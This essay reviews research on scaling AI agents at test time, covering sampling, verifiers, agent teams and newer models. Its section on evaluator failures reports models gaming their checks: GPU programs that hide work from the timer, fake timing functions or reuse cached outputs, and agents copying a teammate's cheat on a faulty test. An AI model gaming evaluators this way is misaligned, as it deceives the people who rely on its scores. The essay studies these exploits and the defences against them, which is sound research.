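*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures when starting fresh sessions becomes better than extending one. It uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one pool has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger pool, so independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Four agent systems on four benchmarks kept improving as their sessions grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing gains. Once a tenfold longer session gains fewer than 400 points, fresh sessions are the better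 use of tokens, provided an evaluator can identify the best result.

### Checking answers found on the web

In web research, evaluating an answer can take much less compute than making another attempt. One question in the BrowseComp benchmark asks for a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game might mean looking through hundreds of series, but checking a suggested game takes only a few searches.

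*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by counting how often an agent used its search tool. The checking agent was the same model, prompted instead to test each condition and give a confidence score.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding an answer | BrowseComp, checking one | GAIA, finding an answer | GAIA, checking one |
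|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

GAIA's questions are easier, and there checking takes nearly as much work as finding. On BrowseComp, the difference makes checks a good investment. A majority vote of eight GLM-4.5 searches got 35.7% of the questions right. Voting over 32 searches instead raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Checking the original eight answers and weighting the vote by the scores raised it to 45%, with only about 100 more calls. (Zeng and colleagues used a sample of 100 questions, so the difference between the two methods is about four questions.)

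They then built "Heavy" versions of several open models. GLM-4.5 Heavy made 32 searches per BrowseComp question and checked each answer four times, or 160 agent runs in total. Its accuracy was 54%, compared with 19% for a single run. OpenAI's o3 scored 55% and OpenAI Deep Research 51.5%, each apparently with one run per question, though a commercial system may do a lot of work within one run. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, GLM-4.5 Heavy scored 49%, well behind o3's 59%.

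In the best result, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research, went from 43% to 69% on BrowseComp with 16 searches per question. GLM-4.5 checked the answers because Tongyi DeepResearch was poor at judging its own.

A single confidence score can hide which requirement an answer fails. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first splits the question into its separate requirements. A typical question in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, has about 13. The system then looks for evidence on each one and labels each requirement supported, contradicted or not found. An answer's score is the share of requirements that the evidence supports. If an answer meets all of them, the system stops searching and submits it.

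The table gives GPT-5-mini's average accuracy and cost per question on four benchmarks. All the methods except the first use up to four searches.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 59.2% | $0.11 |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | $0.41 |
| The answer the model was most confident in | 65.8% | $0.41 |
| One overall score from a checking agent | 64.7% | $0.59 |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | $0.45 |

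Most of the gain over majority voting came from using the confidence the model had already reported, which needed no extra checks. FineVerify added another 1.6 points, or about nine of the 564 questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, FineVerify's accuracy rose from 60.5% with four searches to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16, while majority voting hardly improved.

With 12 searches per question, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than GPT-5, a larger and stronger model that presumably searched once. Those 12 searches cost about $1 before any checks, if the system never stops early. Using GPT-5-mini this way therefore saves money only if a GPT-5 run costs more than that.

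More searches helped so much because FineVerify made almost no selection errors on this benchmark. Four searches found a correct answer to only 61% of the questions, but FineVerify chose a correct answer on 99% of those. On DeepSearchQA, which uses the live web, it chose a correct answer on 89% of the questions for which the searches had found one. In one case, the checker needed 2023 figures from a page that showed 2022 by default. It couldn't operate the control that changes the year, so it labelled a true statement "not found".

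### Agents without a specialized task

Software repair and web research both suit this approach, because a developer can prepare the right tools and it is roughly clear what a judge should look for. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that aren't told in advance what kind of request they will get. Its benchmark mixes 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and always gives the agent the tools for all of them. This setup alone reduced GPT-5's average score from 60.9 to 47.1.

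To test longer runs, the researchers told agents that tried to stop to keep working until they had filled a set amount of context. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on search tasks rose only until the context reached 112,000 tokens. On other tasks, some models got worse from the start. Agents often lost correct answers that they had found in shorter runs. Guidance from GPT-5 during the run raised the scores but didn't prevent the later decline.

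Going from one run to four also raised coverage by about half on average. But the agents often failed to pick the right run, and in some cases their choices got worse with more runs.

Li and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was generally a worse judge of runs than the models that produced them, perhaps because a model finds its own reasoning easier to follow. This seems to conflict with the terminal tasks in the second section, where GLM-5.2 judged a small model's runs better than the small model did. The conflict may come from how Li and colleagues measured self-judgment, which was by the share of correct runs that the judge accepted. A judge that accepted everything would get a perfect score, so a strict judge can score lower even if it rejects far more wrong runs.

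### Agents that share their progress

In repeated sampling, one run can't use what another has discovered. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) lets identical agents work in parallel and share a message log and a list of scores, with no agent in charge. Each agent has to start with a different approach, and may adopt another agent's approach only after that approach has produced a clearly better measured result.

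Sharing results can save time when different agents are quick at different steps. Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B would need five for the first and one for the second. Working separately, each finishes after six hours. If they share results, A completes the first step after an hour and B completes the second an hour later, so the task takes two hours. Independent sampling would be as fast only if a single agent were quick at both steps.

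Park and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Every agent had the same limit on its actions.

| Agents | Games solved, working independently | Games solved, communicating | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

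A communicating agent wrote nearly twice as many tokens as an independent one, so the saving in tokens was smaller than the saving in agents. Independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens to match the team of three and 4.9 times as many to match the team of five.

The multipliers depend on very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and two of those account for most of the gain. On one, the success rate rose from about 40% with five independent agents to 100% with a team. On the other, all 64 single runs failed while teams succeeded 65% of the time, and even a very large number of independent agents might never have matched that. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on this benchmark, a far bigger improvement than Sonnet got from communication.

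Teams lost this advantage below about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Independent agents did better there because the teams put part of their effort into coordination. On two games, Park and colleagues also divided one agent's normal action limit among five communicating agents, and the team did worse than the single agent.

It also disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell whether they have made progress. The official tests run only at the end, and the checks available earlier may cover only some of the requirements. Single agents solved 52.5% of the tasks, teams of two solved 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4%. The last figure is coverage, since only the official tests could identify which of the two results to submit. A team produces a single result, so a user without those tests might still prefer a team. The experiment was small,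 with two team runs per task.

Teams of a weaker model beat a stronger model on a problem with a clear score, which was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.945 in three hours, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 independent Sonnet agents. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.893 in the best of 12 single runs of up to 72 hours each, and the better of two teams of four Opus agents scored 0.922. The Sonnet teams' result may be partly luck, though, because the better of two longer Sonnet team runs scored only 0.910.

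### Many small teams against a stronger model

A developer with a large budget may do better to run several separate teams of agents than one huge team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* tests this with Qwen3.8-27B on long tasks such as writing GPU programs and formal proofs. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. The ten teams also beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average.

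The paper's explanation is that the best of several attempts scores above the average, typically by about 1.5 standard deviations for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On the graph-classification task from the first section, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single large team doesn't get this gain, and its mean score doesn't reliably rise with its size. The mean fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

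The researchers also compared these teams with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, at equal dollar cost. One Qwen team cost about as much as one or two Sol agents. When the budget was the cost of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On one task, a formal proof, a single Sol agent beat a single Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, while five Sol agents scored 47.9 at the same cost. Sol's results varied little from run to run, so it gained less from extra attempts.

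This is one of the better results for the weaker model, because both sides had the same budget and kept their best attempt. However, the prices are not quite comparable, because the researchers priced Qwen by GPU time and Sol by OpenAI's charge per token, which presumably includes a profit.

The Sol agents also worked alone, and they might have done better in teams. Park and colleagues gave four Sol agents 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The best of four independent agents wrote a 3,160-byte program, larger than the best human solution, which was 2,461 bytes. Four agents that communicated with each other produced a 1,957-byte program.

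## What happens when the evaluator is wrong or can be exploited?

If an evaluator sometimes accepts wrong candidates, its mistakes limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, no matter how many attempts are made. Guided search can do even worse, because it may find a flaw in the evaluator and then produce more candidates that exploit it.

### The limit on accuracy

Suppose each of a model's attempts is correct with probability p. The evaluator accepts every correct attempt and accepts each wrong one with probability f. The system samples until the evaluator accepts an attempt, then submits it.

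On any attempt, the evaluator accepts a correct candidate with probability p and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the system tries again. So the probability that a submitted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that the system submits something, but they don't make the submission more reliable.

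| Success rate per attempt | Highest possible accuracy if f = 10% | Highest possible accuracy if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

Weaker models suffer more because they give the evaluator more wrong candidates to accept by mistake. To match a stronger model that is right with probability s on a single attempt, the weak model needs an evaluator with

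f ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − s) / s)

If the strong model is right 60% of the time, a weak model with a 20% success rate can match it only if f is at most 17%. At a 5% success rate the limit is 3.5%, and at 1% it is 0.7%.

Rejecting correct candidates is usually a smaller problem than accepting incorrect ones. If f is zero, these rejections only mean that the system needs more attempts. If f isn't zero, rejecting half of the correct candidates reduces the highest possible accuracy as much as doubling f would.

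### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Each problem has a few original tests, and later versions of the benchmarks add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the evaluator and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the added ones. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, and 50 per MBPP problem.

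The weaker the model, the more often its programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. For several models, this happened so often that a program that passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o. Those models couldn't match GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they were given.

One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's function also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

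Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the problems less well, which would give those models a higher f. But the formula predicts much the same pattern even if f is equal for all models, because weaker models have a lower p.

More attempts can even make results worse if wrong answers are harmful. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on half of the problems (p = 50%) and a 1% chance on the other half (p = 1%), and the evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers (f = 10%). After one attempt per problem, 23% of the accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, half of them are wrong, because the system eventually submits an answer to every hard problem too. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the system averages 0.18 points per problem with one attempt, 0.25 with up to three, and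 about zero with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in their HumanEval data. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. For some models, the best limit was much higher when wrong programs did less harm.

This limit doesn't always stop a weaker model from outperforming a stronger one. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts roughly matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter model's single answer on the extended versions of both benchmarks. The smaller model was already fairly good at these problems, so few of its accepted programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues also found that a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests for those problems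 would have raised the limit considerably.

The formula also assumes that the system submits the first candidate to pass. A system that collects several passing programs and compares their outputs on new inputs has more information, so it can exceed the limit.

### Search that finds the flaw

In the formula, wrong candidates get through by chance. A system that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can also favor wrong ones systematically. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator to score higher than any legitimate candidate can. The system selects such a candidate whenever one appears. The chance that at least one appears is 1% with 10 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. The reported settings for SimpleTES allow about 50,000 candidates.

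If a candidate scored well because of a flaw in the evaluator, testing it again will give the same false score. The developer could catch the error with a second test if it came from random noise.

Guided search makes this worse by putting the exploit into later prompts as an example of success. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of which candidates to build on. The exploit's descendants then fill the history, which wastes the rest of the search.

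In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe HASE, a system that trains a model to search for solutions and to repair its own evaluator. In the circle-packing problem, they began with an evaluator that didn't check whether circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The model soon scored 35.5, while the best valid packings score about 2.64.

After HASE added both checks, the model found a smaller gap. The evaluator still allowed overlaps up to 10⁻⁸, but the task allowed only 10⁻¹². Such an overlap adds almost nothing to the score, but it makes the packing invalid. Once HASE fixed this too, the search reached 2.635983, matching AlphaEvolve's result.

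A developer who looks only for scores that seem too good will miss some exploits. In the same paper's Heilbronn triangle experiment, the evaluator didn't check that the points were inside the triangle, and the model placed them far outside. This earned a score of 0.0271, which is below AlphaEvolve's valid 0.0365.

The researchers deliberately left out the Heilbronn check, and the circle-packing evaluator was also incomplete from the start. So these experiments show how a search exploits a missing check, but not how often developers forget one. Loose tolerances are also not the main reason that packings fail. In *SpecEvo* (2026), a search for ways to pack 21 circles into a rectangle, overlapping circles were by far the most common error. Most of these overlaps were large, because the programs had enlarged the circles without rechecking the distances.

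Another project ran into exploits by accident. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to find a program that decides which stored tokens a language model should keep when memory is limited. The evaluator didn't check that programs stayed within the limit, and the search found one that exceeded it, so the researchers added a check. In a larger run, the search made the same kind of change in code it wasn't supposed to edit, which OpenEvolve doesn't prevent. The researchers discarded the final program and reported one from 191 iterations earlier.

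### Programs that fool the clock

A GPU can work on several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time, but the benchmark KernelBench timed only the main stream. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write fast GPU programs, and 82 of 250 programs moved their work to other streams. The timer therefore missed much of the work, and the programs appeared 18 times as fast overall.

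*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports how often its checks caught AI agents' GPU programs exploiting the evaluator. The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common methods were:

| Method | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 |
| Replacing the timing function with one that reports shorter times | 134 |
| Moving work to a stream that the timer doesn't watch | 100 |
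| Saving correct outputs during the correctness check and reusing them during timing | 67 |

Some users would accept lower precision for more speed, so it is not always a trick. The other three methods produce nothing useful. The total includes only the exploits that the checks caught, so the true number may be higher.

A better base model can reduce the problem. *Kevin* (2025), which also trained a model to write GPU programs, first used a 7-billion-parameter model that often just copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When a model can't write a correct program of its own, exploits may be the only candidates that earn any reward, so training reinforces them. *Kevin* then switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but also made the checks stricter because the larger model still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones unchanged.

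Strong models, too, can produce exploits on difficult tasks. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that models exploited realistic software optimization tasks even though honest solutions existed.

### Accurate scores that don't transfer

Even when every score is accurate, the search can miss the true objective because the evaluator covers too few cases. In the sorting example, a routine might be fastest on the programmer's processor but slow on others.

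Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark of 140 tasks that involve designing better machine learning methods, such as optimizers or loss functions. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and a good method should work in all of them. In one experiment, they let two search systems see scores from only two of the three settings.

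The two systems were OpenEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro and TTT-Discover's method, which trains the model during the search, with a smaller Qwen model. In both, the extra evaluation maintained or raised scores in the visible settings but lowered them in the hidden setting.

This experiment covered only a few tasks that run quickly, including two for TTT-Discover's method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Lyu and colleagues also found the opposite in their main experiment, where agents made improvements on their own and could run at most three tests before submitting a method. For most models, especially the strong ones, the gap between familiar settings and an unfamiliar one shrank between the first test and the final submission.

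Feedback from a few tests can lead to a better method, but a long search against the same two settings may overfit them. Lyu and colleagues recommend testing in a wider variety of settings, which takes more evaluation per candidate, so a search with a fixed budget can test fewer candidates.

### Exploits that spread between agents

Many of the systems in the last two sections give agents a shared record of what other agents have tried. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when that record contains a cheat. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

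When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching a cheat often didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so the record marked nearly all of them as rejected. Even so, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

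Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and the record also gives them working code for a test they can't otherwise pass. The second explanation would explain why some agents copied rejected cheats.

The choice of model mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, and cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

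These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary search, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass every test. Most evaluators give honest candidates a good score. But guided search depends on showing models what has worked before, so a developer who finds an exploit should probably remove it from the history, not just mark it as rejected.

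### A stricter check or more attempts

A stricter check can raise the limit on accuracy far more than extra attempts can. If a model has a 5% success rate, reducing the share of wrong candidates the evaluator accepts from 10% to 1% raises the highest possible accuracy from 34% to 84%. The system then needs an average of 17 attempts before it submits something, up from seven, so a larger sampling budget also becomes more useful.

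*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of a stricter check and a larger sampling budget in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote either 8 or 32 programs for each practice problem. The researchers used a check to select the same number of programs in every case, trained the model on those, and measured how many new problems it solved in one attempt.

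Increasing the number of candidates from eight to 32 raised accuracy by 1.6 points under a strict check, which required a program to pass every test. The same increase made no clear difference under a lenient check. The strict check with eight candidates beat the lenient one with 32 by 1.8 points, using a quarter of the sampling and testing.

The lenient check was an extreme case, however. It selected programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all of them, so every program it selected was wrong. A more realistic version also accepted fully correct programs. With eight candidates each, the strict check beat that version by only 1.0 point.

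A lenient check can be nearly useless even when it looks reasonable. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete video games. One check only required that the game engine could open and close the project. It accepted 887 of 888 games, but only 73 of those started without errors. Training the model on games that passed this check didn't help. When it was trained instead on the same number of games that started without errors, the share of its games that did so, among kinds it hadn't trained on, rose from 8.8% to 13.6%.

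A strict check will also reject some good candidates. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiments, withholding three-quarters of the correct programs for each problem didn't measurably change accuracy when the number of training examples stayed the same. Replacing a quarter of the examples with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. But in reinforcement learning, rejecting correct programs pushed the model away from good solutions, because a rejected program counts against the model.

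Some training methods can tolerate an imperfect evaluator. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Plesner and colleagues (2026), in which reinforcement learning with up to 15% random errors came within two points of training without errors. Those errors changed on every pass through the data, so the model couldn't learn to rely on them. An evaluator that lacks an overlap check makes the same mistake every time, so a model could learn to exploit it.

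### Tests that the search doesn't see

Another remedy is to judge the winner with tests that the search never used. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends this and also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the model can't see. It suggests running each program twice on the same input to catch outputs that depend on chance, and checking for programs that finish suspiciously fast, since they may contain the answers rather than compute them.

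Hidden tests are good at finding wrong programs, but they don't show why a program is wrong. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was very good at recognizing clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added little. The 154 problems are hard, so an honest program might often fail a hidden test too. Hidden tests are still worth running for someone who just wants a correct program, because they can catch wrong programs whether or not the agent cheated.

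Hidden tests also lose their value if the developer keeps searching for a candidate that passes them, because the tests then become part of the search. HASE deliberately makes an external check part of the search to improve its evaluator. After each phase, it compares the evaluator's scores with a reliable external evaluator's and uses any disagreement to guide repairs. This fixed both circle-packing flaws, but it can fix only flaws that some candidate has already exposed.

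### Scoring again in a separate environment

An agent that can change its own environment might also change how the evaluator behaves. The developers of Beam, a model trained on software tasks, therefore moved each proposed repair into a separate environment before running the tests. They also removed later versions of the code that might contain the solution (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). A model then reviewed every repair that passed the tests, and repairs it judged to be exploits earned no reward.

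Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses a similar review during search. After a candidate passes, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it really solves the problem. If not, Vesper doesn't build on that candidate. This adds an agent session for each passing candidate, but it prevents an exploit from shaping the rest of the search.

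A model that scores quality can itself be exploited. In the video game benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, a model scores each game's appearance. Replacing plain colored shapes with randomly chosen pictures multiplied the art score by 1.8, with no change to the game's code. A model that checks whether a program cheats has a narrower task, but a search that runs long enough may find programs that fool it too.

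Detection doesn't remove every exploit either. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports that a system for detecting and responding to exploits reduced them by 55% in reinforcement learning. The remaining 45% would still be a serious problem for a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

Several different evaluators may be harder to exploit than one. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, searched for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. They had a model write 42 scoring rules, then ranked programs by a vote that gave more weight to rules that tended to agree with the others. They compared scoring methods by the largest puzzle that each search's best program could usually solve.

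| Scoring method | Variables in the largest puzzle usually solved |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 453 |
| Vote among many rules | 1,280 |
| One expert-written rule, first run | 2,560 |
| One expert-written rule, second run | 640 |

The expert's rule gave both the best result and a much worse one, so two runs are too few to tell which method is better on average. Three shorter searches with rules chosen for their flaws never improved on the starting program. A vote therefore seems most useful when nobody knows which rule to trust. It doesn't help if most of the rules share a flaw, because their agreement gives those rules more weight.

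### What a proof checker leaves open

NIST, the US standards agency, writes that scoring functions should capture what the evaluator's designer intends and resist gaming by the model. A proof checker such as Lean resists gaming very well because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This makes f effectively zero, which removes the limit on accuracy, so even a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can produce a reliable answer.

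The first requirement depends on the formal statement. Suppose the programmer asks for a sorting routine together with a proof that its output is always in order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition with a valid proof. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Even then, the statement doesn't cover speed, which the programmer still has to measure.

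So a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses what they want. This can take expertise, but if the statement stays fixed, they need to do it only once, however many proofs the model attempts. If the model also writes the statements, someone has to check each new one.

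## Do better base models make extra evaluation less useful?

Most comparisons so far are between a weaker model with more evaluation and a stronger model from about the same time. But base models improve every few months, and each new one may change how much extra evaluation helps. One hypothesis is that better models will make elaborate loops of proposing and testing unnecessary, just as Noam Brown expects them to make harnesses unnecessary. Another is that better models make more progress with the same extra compute, which would make extra evaluation more valuable over time.

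A better base model can make extra evaluation less useful on easy problems and more useful on hard ones. Suppose a perfect evaluator checks every attempt, and a new model raises the success rate per attempt from 20% to 90% on an easy problem and from 0.1% to 20% on a hard one.

| Problem | Model | One attempt | Five attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Old | 20% | 67% | 47 points |
| Easy | New | 90% | nearly 100% | 10 points |
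| Hard | Old | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Hard | New | 20% | 67% | 47 points |

Four extra attempts lose most of their value on the easy problem and become worthwhile on the hard one. So a benchmark that new models nearly solve will tend to support the first hypothesis, and a harder benchmark will tend to support the second. The answer also depends on how we measure the gain. In the VERITAS experiment, search proved fewer additional theorems for the better model, but about the same share of the theorems that each model had missed.

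### The same task with a newer model

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu asked coding agents to implement Zstd, a file compression format, from its written specification. Some prompts added an instruction, such as to use formal proofs or fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs). Luu ran each of the 26 prompts 80 times at each level of reasoning effort. A run succeeded only if the program passed every hidden test.

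With GPT-5.6 Sol, the plain prompt did well above average. The agents followed the other instructions only superficially. For example, they tested a feature that reads four streams of data by giving it four identical streams, which can't reveal whether the program mixes them up. More testing of this kind costs money and finds few errors.

Luu, in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, then repeated the experiment with the newer model.

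| Model | Reasoning effort | Runs that passed all hidden tests | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | about 63% | $3.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | about 77% | $5.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | over 99% | $1 |

Sol at medium effort would need five runs, costing $17.50 in total, and an evaluator as good as the hidden tests to reach 99% through repeated sampling. The break-even formula is more reliable than usual here because every run attempts the same task. The better model cost so much less that extra evaluation of the older one wasn't worthwhile.

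Zstd was now too easy to show whether Astra could benefit from more testing, so Luu tried a harder task, implementing the document converter Pandoc. No prompt led to a fully correct program, even after an average of about 14 rounds of work. This time, many of the testing instructions produced better results than the plain prompt. Astra also seemed to use the techniques more competently than Sol. Its fuzzing exercised different parts of the program and found real bugs, whereas Sol's had mostly repeated the same paths.

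The Pandoc result supports the second hypothesis only weakly. Luu could afford just 25 runs per prompt, which cost about $90,000 in total, and warns that the plain prompt's results may have been bad luck.

### ARC-AGI since 2024

Each puzzle in the original version of the ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o alone solved about 5% of the puzzles, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an announcement from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

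Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reached 50% on 100 public test puzzles with the same model and a large evaluation budget. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, and the system tested each one on the example pairs. It then showed the model what the 12 most promising programs had produced and drew about 3,000 corrected versions. The programs that passed all the examples voted on the answer, and the system could submit three guesses. (ARC Prize gives a score of 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle.)

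Doubling the number of first drafts added about three points to the score. The corrections raised it from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 50% without them would have taken 100,000 drafts per puzzle. Even with corrections, reaching 70% would have taken about two million samples per puzzle.

Six months later, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a puzzle. The comparison with GPT-4o isn't exact, because these scores come from a different set of 100 puzzles and OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles. But the gap is too large for thousands of extra samples from GPT-4o to have closed it.

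More sampling still helped o3, though each doubling added about 1.6 points, roughly half as much as with GPT-4o. The share of unsolved puzzles fell by almost half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But the sampling cost far more than the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize could pay a person.

Counting only the six samples also understates how much o3 searched, because each sample used about 56,000 tokens on average. ARC Prize speculated that the model was searching through possible lines of reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator model. If so, o3 was doing internally part of what Greenblatt's loop had done around GPT-4o.

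Competition entries still use search on newer versions of the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) links the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, so these entries do more than ask a model for one answer. They still cost little to run, since ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a compute limit for competition entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

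The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games instead of grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote, while the other also kept Astra's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
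|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning per move lowered the total cost because Astra needed fewer moves to finish a game. Each move in this benchmark also tests how the game works, so the model was replacing some trial and error with reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence for the first hypothesis.

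*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the top score to the second harness. That harness clearly mattered, but it works by giving the model access to its own earlier work. It doesn't propose moves, test them or choose among attempts, so it is much closer to Brown's ideal of no harness than to Greenblatt's thousands of programs.

### Mathematics from single prompts

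In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. On many problems, a better model now makes outer loops like those of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve unnecessary.

A single prompt can still use a lot of compute, because the model may have reasoned for a long time and tried many approaches before it wrote anything down. It also made progress on only about 9% of the problems, so a longer search could still be tried on most of them. Someone still has to check the output. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. About 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project.

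A stronger model can also solve problems that no weaker model had solved, as GPT-5.2 Pro did in FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on a revised version of that tier.

### Newer models with larger budgets

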